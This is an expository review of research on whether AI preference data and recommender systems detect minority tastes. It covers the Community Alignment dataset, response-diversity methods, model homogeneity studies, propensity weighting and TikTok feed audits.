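Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, first measured how far people's preferences differ from what models write. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and picked one of four short responses to each. Meta's model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all four. One was its default response, and the researchers selected the other three by hand so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

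In 70% of the sets, the responses varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy and diversity.

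Picking a secular-rational or self-expression response counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. Each person's position on each of the two dimensions was the average of their scores. People within each country differed widely, though most were near the middle. The five countries differed little, perhaps because the prompts were about everyday matters.

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely. They used GPT-4o to classify which end of the dimension each answer was on, relative to the balanced response. On responses the researchers had labeled themselves, its classifications matched their labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions.

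Prompting in Hindi also moved some models towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B emphasized inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but saving time and removing economic barriers in Hindi.

The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch, because it excludes every case in which someone picked the default response. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, whereas random picks would give 25%. The default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so the figure omits many choices that agree with the models. When Zhang and colleagues included these choices, people's scores moved towards self-expression, but many people in every country stayed on the survival side. The balance between traditional and secular-rational values hardly changed.

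The individual scores are also noisy. If the prompts were evenly split between the two dimensions, an American saw about seven per dimension, and fewer than three remained after removing the default choices. Someone who picked at random among the other three responses would get a score with a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the measured variation between people must be chance. The finding that many people choose traditional or survival responses when they can is more reliable than the exact percentage.

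Raising the temperature does not reliably widen the range of values in a model's responses. At a temperature of 1, 15% of sets of four responses contained at least one traditional response and 30% contained at least one survival response, averaged across models. Zhang and colleagues also tried lower temperatures and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the values that appeared. Temperature makes word choice more random, but a reply can be worded differently and still express the same secular values.

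### Negatively correlated sampling

When a model generates four responses independently, each is likely to be typical of that model. Negatively correlated sampling makes a response less likely to be included if the set already contains a similar one, as determinantal point processes do for recommendations. Zhang and colleagues achieve this by prompting one model to write all four responses in a single output, so each new response can depend on the earlier ones. They instruct the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", without naming any particular value such as religion or security.

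With this prompt, the share of sets containing a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. If every independent response had the same chance of being traditional, a 15% chance for a set of four would mean a 4% chance for each response, and a set would need 23 independent responses to reach 60%. It would need even more if the chance varied from prompt to prompt.

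When a user was procrastinating and wanted to chat, all four of GPT-4o's independent replies began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new prompt, one reply suggested that the user might need a break, one offered to talk through the task, one proposed working on it for five minutes, and one described slowing down as valuable in itself. The user's choice among these replies shows whether they want company or a push to start the task.

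Coverage is still far from complete, since 40% of the sets contain no traditional response. Four responses also can't represent every small group, and the model determines which values appear. For the bereaved user, the model might add one Christian reply but none that would suit a Buddhist.

The balance of a set matters as well, because adding a single unusual response to an otherwise uniform set can reveal a minority preference but exaggerate how common it is. Suppose 40% of people prefer a religious reply, and the set contains one religious reply and three almost identical secular ones. The religious reply gets 40% of the picks, and each secular reply gets 20%. Developers often turn each pick into three pairs, in which the chosen response beats each of the others. The religious reply then wins 40 of every 60 pairs against any one secular reply, so a reward model would estimate that 67%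 of people prefer it. With two replies of each kind, the same calculation gives the correct 40%.

### What models learn from more varied sets

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether varied sets improve training. They used 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing, all from PRISM, an earlier and unusually diverse preference dataset. They compared three kinds of candidate set: independent responses from one Llama model, negatively correlated responses from the same model, and PRISM's original responses from 21 models. For each set, GPT-4o picked the response that best expressed a given kind of value, such as traditional values.

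They used the results to adapt two Llama models in four ways: putting ten examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on the chosen responses, direct preference optimization, and GRPO. GPT-4o then compared each adapted model's responses with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means the adapted model expressed the value no more strongly than before. The table shows the win rates for the 70-billion-parameter model after direct preference optimization.

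| Value to learn | Independent responses, one model | Independent responses, 21 models | Negatively correlated responses, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

By Zhang and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning raised performance from near chance to around 70–90%. Performance on secular-rational values improved less, reaching only 55% to 70%, probably because the original models already expressed them. Showing examples in the prompt was the weakest method for most values. For survival values on the smaller model, it did slightly worse with negatively correlated responses (43%) than with responses from 21 models (49%).

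The comparison using GRPO is not entirely fair. To stop models from collapsing into refusals, the researchers often used a stronger penalty for departing from the original model when training on independent responses. For the larger model and survival values, the penalty was eight times as strong, which would limit how much the model could learn. Direct preference optimization used equal penalties in nearly every case and showed gains of similar size, so the penalty can't explain the whole result.

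A bigger limitation is that GPT-4o chose the preferred responses and also scored the trained models. Its errors matter less than they might seem, because the experiment tests whether training can recover the preferences of whoever makes the choices. GPT-4o's preferences were hard to learn from similar responses and much easier from varied ones. But GPT-4o always chose the response that most strongly expressed one value. Real people are less consistent and care about several things at once, so their preferences would be harder to learn.

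The experiments covered only two value dimensions. They are strong evidence that ordinary candidate sets can hide even very common preferences, but weaker evidence that negatively correlated sampling reveals preferences in general, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The prompt specifies diverse values, so it may do little for someone who wants a different kind of humor or level of detail.

### The Community Alignment dataset

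Using this method, Zhang and colleagues built and published Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English, whereas PRISM's 27,172 comparisons are almost all in English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response. In later turns, all four responses were negatively correlated. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

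At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement about the same responses. The median annotator made 67 comparisons. If the coverage rates above applied to all 67, a traditional response would appear in about 40 of them, compared with about 10 under independent sampling. Many choices from each person also help researchers distinguish lasting preferences from mistakes.

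The dataset may still miss some minorities. All annotators needed some English to read the instructions, and they were more educated than the researchers had intended. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people who match their countries' populations fairly closely in age, gender and ethnicity, but not in education or politics.

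The researchers' prepared prompts also excluded politics and mental and emotional health, so a message from a bereaved user would probably appear only if an annotator wrote it. Annotators wrote many prompts themselves, and their instructions encouraged them to raise subjects that mattered to them, including religion and family.

### How alike are current models?

Combining responses from several models makes a candidate set more varied only if the models respond differently. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts based on real conversations, and measured their similarity with embeddings. Random pairs of responses to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different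 models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing these scores with those of random pairs exaggerates the problem, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so the models are still repetitive, but less than the raw scores suggest.

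The original study's best-known example is a metaphor about time, where it described two main groups of responses, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, but the responses also included 36 less common comparisons, such as pickpockets and glaciers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study reports human answers to show whether people are more original. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some in a small pilot, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

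In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. When asked to pick any word at all, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data. When models did not give the most common answer, they tended to agree on the second one. For example, 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard.

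Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are given those of all the other models. Each additional bit of surprise means the other models are half as likely to give those answers. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models have mostly become more conventional over time. GPT-3.5 scored 2.06 bits, compared with 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude models also became more conventional up to Opus 4.5, which had the lowest score of all at 1.00, but Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Parikh found no overall trend across developers after accounting for the models' size and price tier.

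Longer answers show a different pattern. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models released between 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. Each newer model's own responses were less varied on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. But responses from different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. These responses differed most in wording, headings, openings and closings, and remained very similar in overall meaning.

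Candidate responses from several 2026 models may therefore look more varied than they are. One reply might have headings and another might end with a question, even though both give the bereaved user the same secular advice. Someone who prefers one reply's layout will choose it for that reason. This fits the training results above, in which responses from 21 models were much less useful than negatively correlated responses from a single model.

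Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments of responses, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about which of several good responses was best. Minority preferences matter most in these cases, so human annotators are hard to replace there.

### Asking for probabilities

Verbalized Sampling also has a model write several responses at once, but has it state a probability for each. For example, a developer can ask for five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. The prompt can also ask for only unusual responses, such as those with probabilities below 10%. The system can then show the whole list or draw one response from it according to the stated probabilities.

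In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the method of that name made a model's poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. They measured variety with embeddings, but people noticed the difference too. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes at 1.83 when the model wrote them separately and 3.01 when it used Verbalized Sampling.

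Most of that gain came from asking for a list, since jokes from a plain list of five scored 2.93. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems, which were rated 1.90 for separate requests, 2.07 for a plain list and 2.39 for Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers in one list. When it gave up to 50 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 84% of the possible answers with stated probabilities and 90% without them.

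A model's stated probabilities can help a system find options to show people, even if they add little variety. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), models played survey respondents. When each simulated person gave definite answers, nobody chose 85 of the 206 options. When the models gave probabilities instead, every option received some probability. But in one of the surveys, the probabilities matched real people's answers considerably worse than the definite answers did. A model's stated probability is therefore not a good estimate of how many people hold a preference. People's reactions to the options can show how popular they are.

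Rewording a prompt also has some effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as poets who avoid clichés. Among responses whose idea the researchers could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

### Several answers in one reply

A chatbot can also include several labeled answers in one reply. For the bereaved user, one part might be for people who find comfort in faith and another for people who don't. Covering the range of views that people hold is called Overton pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish it from matching how common each view is and from answering from one stated perspective. They point out that a reply can contain many views, including some that nobody in the relevant population holds, and still omit some that people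 do hold.

Many questions have more than one widely held answer. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found that in 56.8% of question-country pairs in international survey data, no answer had more than 60% support. A chatbot that gives only one answer in such a case leaves out the views of at least 40% of respondents.

When a reply includes both answers, a thumbs-up on the whole reply doesn't show which one the user preferred. Labeling the answers helps because the user can ask for more of one, and the system can record that request as a choice. Some people will read the answer they like and leave, which provides no data about their preference.

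Replies that present several views may also feel less personal. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a benchmark in which an AI judge estimates whether a user would feel that the entire reply represents their view. Replies that take one position often score higher on this test than replies that present several. The researchers changed the judge's instructions so that it checked only whether the user's view appeared somewhere in the reply. That is a reasonable test of coverage, but a grieving person might still dislike reading advice meant for somebody else.

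### Clarifying questions

A chatbot can ask what the user wants before answering, instead of writing several replies. Asking whether the user would like to talk about faith could reveal in one turn what might otherwise take dozens of comparisons. It also spares the user from reading replies they don't want. But the chatbot has to ask about the right thing, and a model that rarely writes religious replies may rarely ask about religion either. People may also find such a question intrusive, or may not know what they want until they see an example.

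*Is That Clear?* (2026) measured how clarifying questions affect the time people spend on a reply. People who had answered such questions reviewed the reply for an average of 55.0 seconds, compared with 80.7 seconds for people who had not. They took about 27% less time to complete the evaluation that followed. The review times don't include answering the questions, so, ignoring the shorter evaluation, the questions save time overall only if people answer them in less than about 26 seconds. Review times were about the same whether or not the reply contained an error, so shorter reviews may mean that the reply was easier to follow, or that people checked it less carefully.

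### What variation costs the people who read it

People in the Community Alignment survey often preferred the default response, which is the clearest sign that deliberately varying responses lowers their quality. In the United States, participants chose the default 61% of the time and one of the three varied responses the other 39%. They lost little by seeing the alternatives, because they could still pick the default. But a service that replaced the default with one of the varied responses at random would probably please fewer people.

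Writing several responses at once can also make each of them worse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that the basic version of Verbalized Sampling and asking for a plain list both lowered quality, though less in larger models. Versions that had the model reason first, or that spread the responses over several turns, improved quality in larger models. However, an AI judge scored the quality, and the models were from 2025. The human raters judged only how different the responses were, not how satisfied they were with them. Schaeffer and colleagues did not establish whether their reworded prompts kept the quality of the metaphors.

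At 240 words a minute, four 60-word responses take a minute to read, compared with 15 seconds for one. An annotator has to read all four whether or not they are alike, so varying them doesn't add words to read. Comparing four different responses might take more thought than comparing similar ones, or less if the favorite is obvious. The Community Alignment study did not compare annotators' time or satisfaction between similar and varied sets, so it doesn't show which is true.

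The burden on ordinary users depends mainly on how often the service asks them to compare responses. If it shows four responses to one request in 20, users read an average of nine extra words per request, which takes about two seconds. Someone who makes five requests a day would see about 90 sets of four a year. At the coverage rates above, about 55 of these sets would include a traditional response, compared with 14 under independent sampling. A service can reduce the number of comparisons by choosing the most informative pairs, as the bandit methods for language models do.

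These figures don't show how users would feel about the interruptions after a year. Each person in the Community Alignment survey saw only 20 prompts, all written by someone else, and people may judge responses differently when the question is their own. A bereaved person who receives four different replies may not want to choose between them. Developers can avoid this by collecting varied comparisons from paid annotators and giving ordinary users one reply at a time, but they will then learn only the preferences that at least one annotator holds.

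## Checking whether minority preferences can still be detected

Operators need to test directly whether a system can detect a rare taste, because a list can be varied and still leave out the same options every time.

### The lowest display probability

Some groups of users may never see a category even when its overall share of displays looks adequate. The operator should therefore calculate each category's display probability within each group and monitor the lowest value instead of the average.

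The lowest display probability that still lets a minority preference be detected depends on how much people use the service. In the earlier example of shrinkage, a rare option needs more than 50 displays to overtake the common one. If choral works have a display probability of 0.7%, someone who plays 20 tracks a day hears about 50 of them in a year. At 0.1%, hearing 50 takes almost seven years.

The operator should also count actual displays, because filters can remove items after ranking. If a group's last 1,000 displays included no choral work, the true chance of showing one is probably below 0.3%. If the chance were 0.3%, a gap that long would occur only 5% of the time.

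*Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) proposes a related measure, which is the highest probability of being shown a given item that a user could achieve by any permitted action, such as changing their ratings. Under epsilon-greedy, this probability is 1 − ε if some set of ratings would rank the item first. Otherwise, it is the small probability that random exploration picks the item, whatever the user does.

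In a test on MovieLens, users could give any ratings to the next ten films in line. Before they rated them, a film's average display probability closely followed its average rating, with a rank correlation of 0.87 under matrix factorization and 0.95 under a nearest-neighbor method. When users chose their ratings to get a particular film recommended, the correlation fell to 0.57 under matrix factorization but only to 0.94 under the nearest-neighbor method. The nearest-neighbor method therefore favors well-liked films regardless of what users do. Curmei and colleagues also prove that developers can alter a matrix factorization model, without changing its current predictions, so that users can bring any item to the top if they can rate enough sufficiently different items.

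A low value on this measure proves that the system has a blind spot, but a high value is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because someone who listens to dance music and has never heard choral music won't strategically rate ten tracks to get choral recommendations.

### A randomized slice of traffic

Display probabilities show whether users can react to an item, but not how they would react. To measure their reactions, a service can replace a small share of its recommendations with items chosen at random rather than by the model's predictions.

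For about two weeks in 2022, the Chinese video app Kuaishou sometimes replaced one video in a recommended list with a random one from a pool of 7,583, as Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) describe in *KuaiRand*. The probability of a replacement was fixed, but the company keeps it secret. The published data contain 1,186,059 random displays to 27,285 users and 12 kinds of reaction, including likes and viewing time. Gao and colleagues left out anyone with fewer than ten random displays, so light users are underrepresented.

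Each remaining user saw about 43 random videos. If a rare category makes up 1% of the pool, users saw an average of about 0.4 videos from it. That is enough to measure how much users as a whole like the category, but not to find out whether a minority loves it. Suppose the service plays each user one choral work and 22% of users like it. This could mean that every user likes 22% of choral works, or that 5% of users like 60% of them and the rest like 20%.

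The service can distinguish shared taste from a minority preference by showing each user a second choral work. If everyone has the same taste, 4.8% of users will like both works, compared with 5.6% if a minority has different taste. Detecting this difference takes roughly 4,000 users. Some people like more of everything, which could produce the same pattern, so the service should check that the pattern is stronger for two choral works than for one choral work and one from another genre.

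### How many reactions are enough

To tell two response rates apart, an operator needs about this many reactions from each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm, and z₂ depends on the desired chance of detecting a real difference. The *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, lists the conventional values as z₁ = 1.960 for a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and z₂ = 0.842 for an 80% chance of detection.

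For rates of 20% and 30%, the calculation is

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.1² = 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 291

*The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, a hospital study, used the same formula and the same two rates but needed only 229 patients per group because it tested for a difference in one direction. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. Distinguishing 20% from 25% takes 1,092 reactions per group.

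Suppose the random slice is 1% of displays and is split equally among 20 genres, so 0.05% of displays are random choral works. Collecting 291 reactions from each group then takes 582,000 displays to that group. A group of 200 people who each watch 400 short videos a day reaches that total in about a week, but a group of 200 who each play 20 tracks a day needs almost five months.

These figures are minimums because the formula assumes independent reactions, and 291 reactions from ten people provide less information than one each from 291 people. Checking 20 genres in ten groups also requires 200 comparisons, which would produce about ten false alarms at the 5% level if no real differences existed. Dividing the 5% threshold by 200 to correct for this raises the number of reactions needed to distinguish 20% from 30% to about 750 per group.

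### Simulated users with planted tastes

A tester can measure how many preferences the system misses by using simulated users, because the tester sets their preferences. An operator can't know this for real users. The tester can give each simulated user a common taste and a rare one, then count the displays until the system shows the rare category more often than it does to otherwise identical users without that taste. The share of simulated users whose rare taste the system never finds matters as much as the average number of displays.

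Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, used this approach on a large production recommender with millions of items. Each simulated user started with one random item. When users had no preferences of their own, the first recommendation was at about the 80th percentile of popularity on average, even when the starting item was in the least popular quarter. Users programmed to avoid popular items gradually moved towards items of middling popularity. After 20 steps, their recommendations still depended on their starting item, so the system had only partly adapted to their unusual taste. Yao and colleagues did not retrain the model during a simulation, so the test covers adaptation to one user but not the whole feedback loop.

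Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, gave TikTok accounts artificial interests. Each account searched for a topic and watched 25 videos about it. It then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. When the topic was sports betting, it made up 44.5% of the 200 videos, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything. Cooking rose from 8.5% to 44.5% and fitness from 1.5% to 38%.

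TikTok can therefore adapt to a rare interest within 200 videos. But these accounts had searched for the interest, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the feed would detect one the user had never expressed. Another audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), gave some simulated users two interests by having them watch 25 cooking videos and then 25 on a polarizing subject. A test of discovery could keep the cooking videos, leave out the second set, and wait for the feed to show the polarizing subject. If each video has a 0.5% chance of being on that subject, 37% of simulated users won't see one in their first 200 videos.

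Results from such tests also go out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier audits more than three years later. They found that watching a video now influenced the feed most, whereas one of the original studies had found that following an account did. The conclusions also changed with the choice of metric and with small changes in the simulated behavior. An operator should therefore choose the metric in advance and repeat the test after each major change to the model.

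Language model developers can test training data in a similar way by programming an annotator with a known preference, as the Community Alignment experiments did with GPT-4o.

### Results by group

Average satisfaction can rise even when a minority becomes less satisfied. If satisfaction rises by 2 percentage points for 95% of users and falls by 20 points for the other 5%, the average still rises by 0.9 points. Reporting results separately for each group exposes the loss. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes studies that group users by how mainstream their tastes are and test whether recommendations are less useful to those with niche tastes.

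Grouping people by their history can hide minority preferences. Someone who would love choral music but has heard only dance will count as a mainstream user, so their loss doesn't show up in the majority's average. It is better to group people by their reactions to random items or their answers to a survey. The report should also count people who have stopped using the service, because a niche group's average can rise when its least satisfied members leave.

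### Correcting the logs instead of the display

A rival remedy leaves the display unchanged and corrects the data afterwards. Inverse propensity weighting divides each logged reaction by the probability of the display that produced it:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ (reaction / display probability)

where N is the number of users and the sum runs over those who saw the option. A like from someone who had a 10% chance of seeing it therefore counts ten times.

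Suppose a service has 1,000 users, and 100 of them are dance fans who would also enjoy choral music. The system wrongly predicts that they wouldn't, so it shows choral works to them less often than to other users.

| | Dance fans | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 100 | 900 |
| Chance of liking the choral work | 60% | 20% |
| Display probability | 10% | 50% |
| Displays | 10 | 450 |
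| Likes | 6 | 90 |
| Likes after weighting | 60 | 180 |

The true rate across all users is 24%. The raw log gives 21% (96 likes from 460 displays), while the weighted total gives exactly 24% (240 likes from 1,000 users).

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) tested the weighting method on film ratings that they had filled in artificially, so they knew every true value. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, mostly favorable ones, as in real data. They then compared two sets of predictions, one that wrongly gave five stars to many films that deserved one and another that wrongly gave five stars to many that deserved four. The first set had a true average error of 0.102 stars and the second 0.026. Estimates from the unweighted ratings were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first set look better although it was worse. Weighting the ratings recovered the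 correct errors.

The method becomes unreliable when display probabilities are small. Suppose each of the 1,000 users has a 60% chance of liking an option. The standard error of the weighted estimate is 7.5 percentage points if the display probability is 10%, 24 points if it is 1%, and 77 points if it is 0.1%. At 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that nobody sees the option, which makes the estimate zero. One like makes the estimate 100%, and two likes make it 200%.

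Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N keeps the estimate below 100%, but it can't supply the missing reactions. Another common solution, clipping, caps the weights but brings back the bias against rarely displayed options. With a cap of 100 and a display probability of 0.1%, the average estimate in this example is 6% instead of 60%. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still lists high variance and the difficulty of setting the right probabilities when the system has not recorded them as challenges for the method.

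Large catalogs make the problem worse. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) considers the method unworkable in production, giving the example of a billion records from an epsilon-greedy system with ε = 0.01. With a million items, each item gets about ten exploratory displays. Weighting whole rankings is harder still because, as *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) explains, every possible ranking needs some chance of appearing. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to pick and order ten items from 100.

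When the display probability is zero, the method fails completely. If the service never shows the choral work to dance fans, their 60 likes are missing from the weighted total, and the estimate falls to 18%. More data will not help. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that a system trained this way can choose a much worse policy than the best available one even with unlimited data. They compare three ways to limit the damage:

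- forbid options that the old system never showed in that context
- fill in the missing reactions with predictions
- allow only policies that seldom choose such options

They found the last of these especially effective. All three make learning from old logs safer, but none shows what the dance fans think of choral music. Predictions would probably repeat the population average. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses logged data where they exist and explores only the options that the log lacks. Weighting can therefore reduce the amount of exploration needed, but not eliminate it.

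### CAFL and the causes of homogenization

Ordinary weighting treats the log as one fixed dataset, although a recommender retrains many times. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) introduces the causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL) to handle this retraining. At each step, earlier reactions influence new recommendations only through the model's current estimates of users' tastes. CAFL therefore weights each reaction by the inverse of the probability that the system would show the item given those estimates. The system can calculate this probability itself.

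Many services never recommend the same item to a user twice, so once an item has been shown, the chance of showing it to that user again is zero. CAFL assumes the user would react the same way at any time, so it reuses the reaction from the earlier step. It still requires that every item had some chance of being shown to every user at some point. The assumption of constant reactions conflicts with the models of changing tastes described earlier, although Krauth and colleagues outline an extension for such models.

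In two simulated environments, CAFL predicted ratings more accurately than the same recommender without the correction, though a model trained on random displays usually did better than CAFL. In a third simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the mean squared error from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier correction reduced it to 1.90.

The homogenization results were less expected. Krauth and colleagues measured the overlap between users' recommendations and compared it with the overlap under a model trained on random data, which has no feedback loop. In the environment based on MovieLens, feedback increased the overlap and CAFL reduced it. In the other environment, which follows the 2018 simulation by Chaney and colleagues, the uncorrected recommender produced less overlap than the model trained on random data, and CAFL increased the overlap.

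The compression in matrix factorization can therefore make recommendations alike even without feedback. An operator who sees recommendations converging should compare them with those of a model trained on random data before concluding that feedback is the cause. The result also weakens the inference from the 2018 simulation that retraining itself makes users more alike.

### Who chooses the categories

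Most of these checks depend on categories that someone chose, so they miss tastes that have no category of their own, as minimum display probabilities do. The two value dimensions in the Community Alignment study similarly leave out humor.

The choice can also be political. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, show that the meaning of diversity in news depends on which model of democracy is assumed. A recommender based on a liberal model follows each reader's own interests, even if those are mainly cat videos and celebrity news. One based on a critical model emphasizes marginalized voices. The same feed could therefore pass an audit under one model and fail under the other.

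A partial solution is to show people some items drawn at random from the whole catalog, ignoring categories, and look for groups of items that the same people like. This can reveal a taste nobody had named. But if a catalog of 100,000 recordings contains 40 choral works, only one random pick in 2,500 will be choral on average. Finding such tastes through written comments takes less effort, because people can describe in their own words what was missing.

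### Can showing an option create the taste?

People may come to like choral music because the service keeps playing it. In that case, a test that plays 50 choral works would partly create the preference it was meant to detect. *SimUSER* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model simulated 50 users who saw only action and horror films. After about 20 pages of recommendations, the simulated users tended to rate these genres higher than before. This shows that such simulations can imitate the effect of repeated exposure, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in people.

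The timing of reactions helps separate the two explanations. If a user likes six of the first ten choral works, the taste was probably there already. If the rate rises slowly from 20% to 60%, the displays may have created the taste, or the system may have become better at choosing choral works for that user. Giving some users the same works in a different order would help rule out better choices by the system. Ordinary recommendations can also create tastes, and on a much larger scale, since the dance listener hears thousands of dance tracks. Avoiding exploration therefore doesn't leave people's tastes untouched.

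### Consent, steering and harmful preferences

Kuaishou inserted its random videos "without user awareness", and some people would object to that. A company can reasonably defend showing random videos by arguing that its ordinary rankings are also experiments of a kind, and that an occasional random video does little harm. But this doesn't justify not telling users about them, since labeling did not lower satisfaction in the earlier film experiment. A service could label its exploration and let people turn it off, though it would learn less about those who do.

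Complaints about steering raise a separate issue. Exploration tries to find out what a person wants, whereas a critical news recommender steers readers towards voices that its designers think they should hear. In practice, the difference depends on what the system does when a person shows little interest. A system that stops recommending choral music after ten works with few likes is exploring, but one that continues for the listener's own good is steering. Vrijenhoek and colleagues regard neither approach as inherently better and leave the choice to media companies, which should at least tell readers which one they use.

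Some rare preferences are harmful. TikTok filled almost half of a feed with sports betting once an account had shown interest, and gambling can be addictive. Fitness videos can lead viewers to content that glorifies eating disorders. An operator can exclude such material from exploration and detect an interest without serving it. It should base exclusions on evidence of harm, because a rule against unusual content in general would also remove content that serves the harmless tastes exploration is supposed to protect.

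### Asking people and giving them controls

Asking users about their tastes may burden them less than experimenting on them. TikTok asks new users to pick topics that interest them. A checklist of 20 genres might take a minute, whereas the earlier search through 20 rare genres reduced each user's likes by about 56. But people can't tick a genre they have never heard of, and they may tick things they only wish they enjoyed.

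User controls work well for removing content. Kaplan and colleagues compared TikTok accounts that had all watched cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it, and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not Interested", which was close to the level for accounts with no history. In ten of 15 further runs on three topics, the "Not Interested" button was significantly more effective than skipping. But TikTok hides the button in the share menu or behind a long press, so many people may never find it.

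The effect doesn't always last. When accounts that had been skipping a topic started watching it again, they received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. This happened in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. The increase was less common when accounts had used "Not Interested". A topic's quick return suits someone whose interest in cooking has revived, but it could be dangerous for someone trying to give up gambling.

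Users can't express a taste for something the feed never shows them by rejecting other videos. They can by searching, and 25 videos found that way were enough to transform the TikTok feeds, but they have to know what to search for. Stated preferences are therefore most useful as a starting point for exploration. In the earlier shrinkage example, if ticking "choral" on a checklist raises the starting estimate from 20% to 35%, 13 displays are enough on average instead of more than 50. People who don't tick the box still need more than 50.
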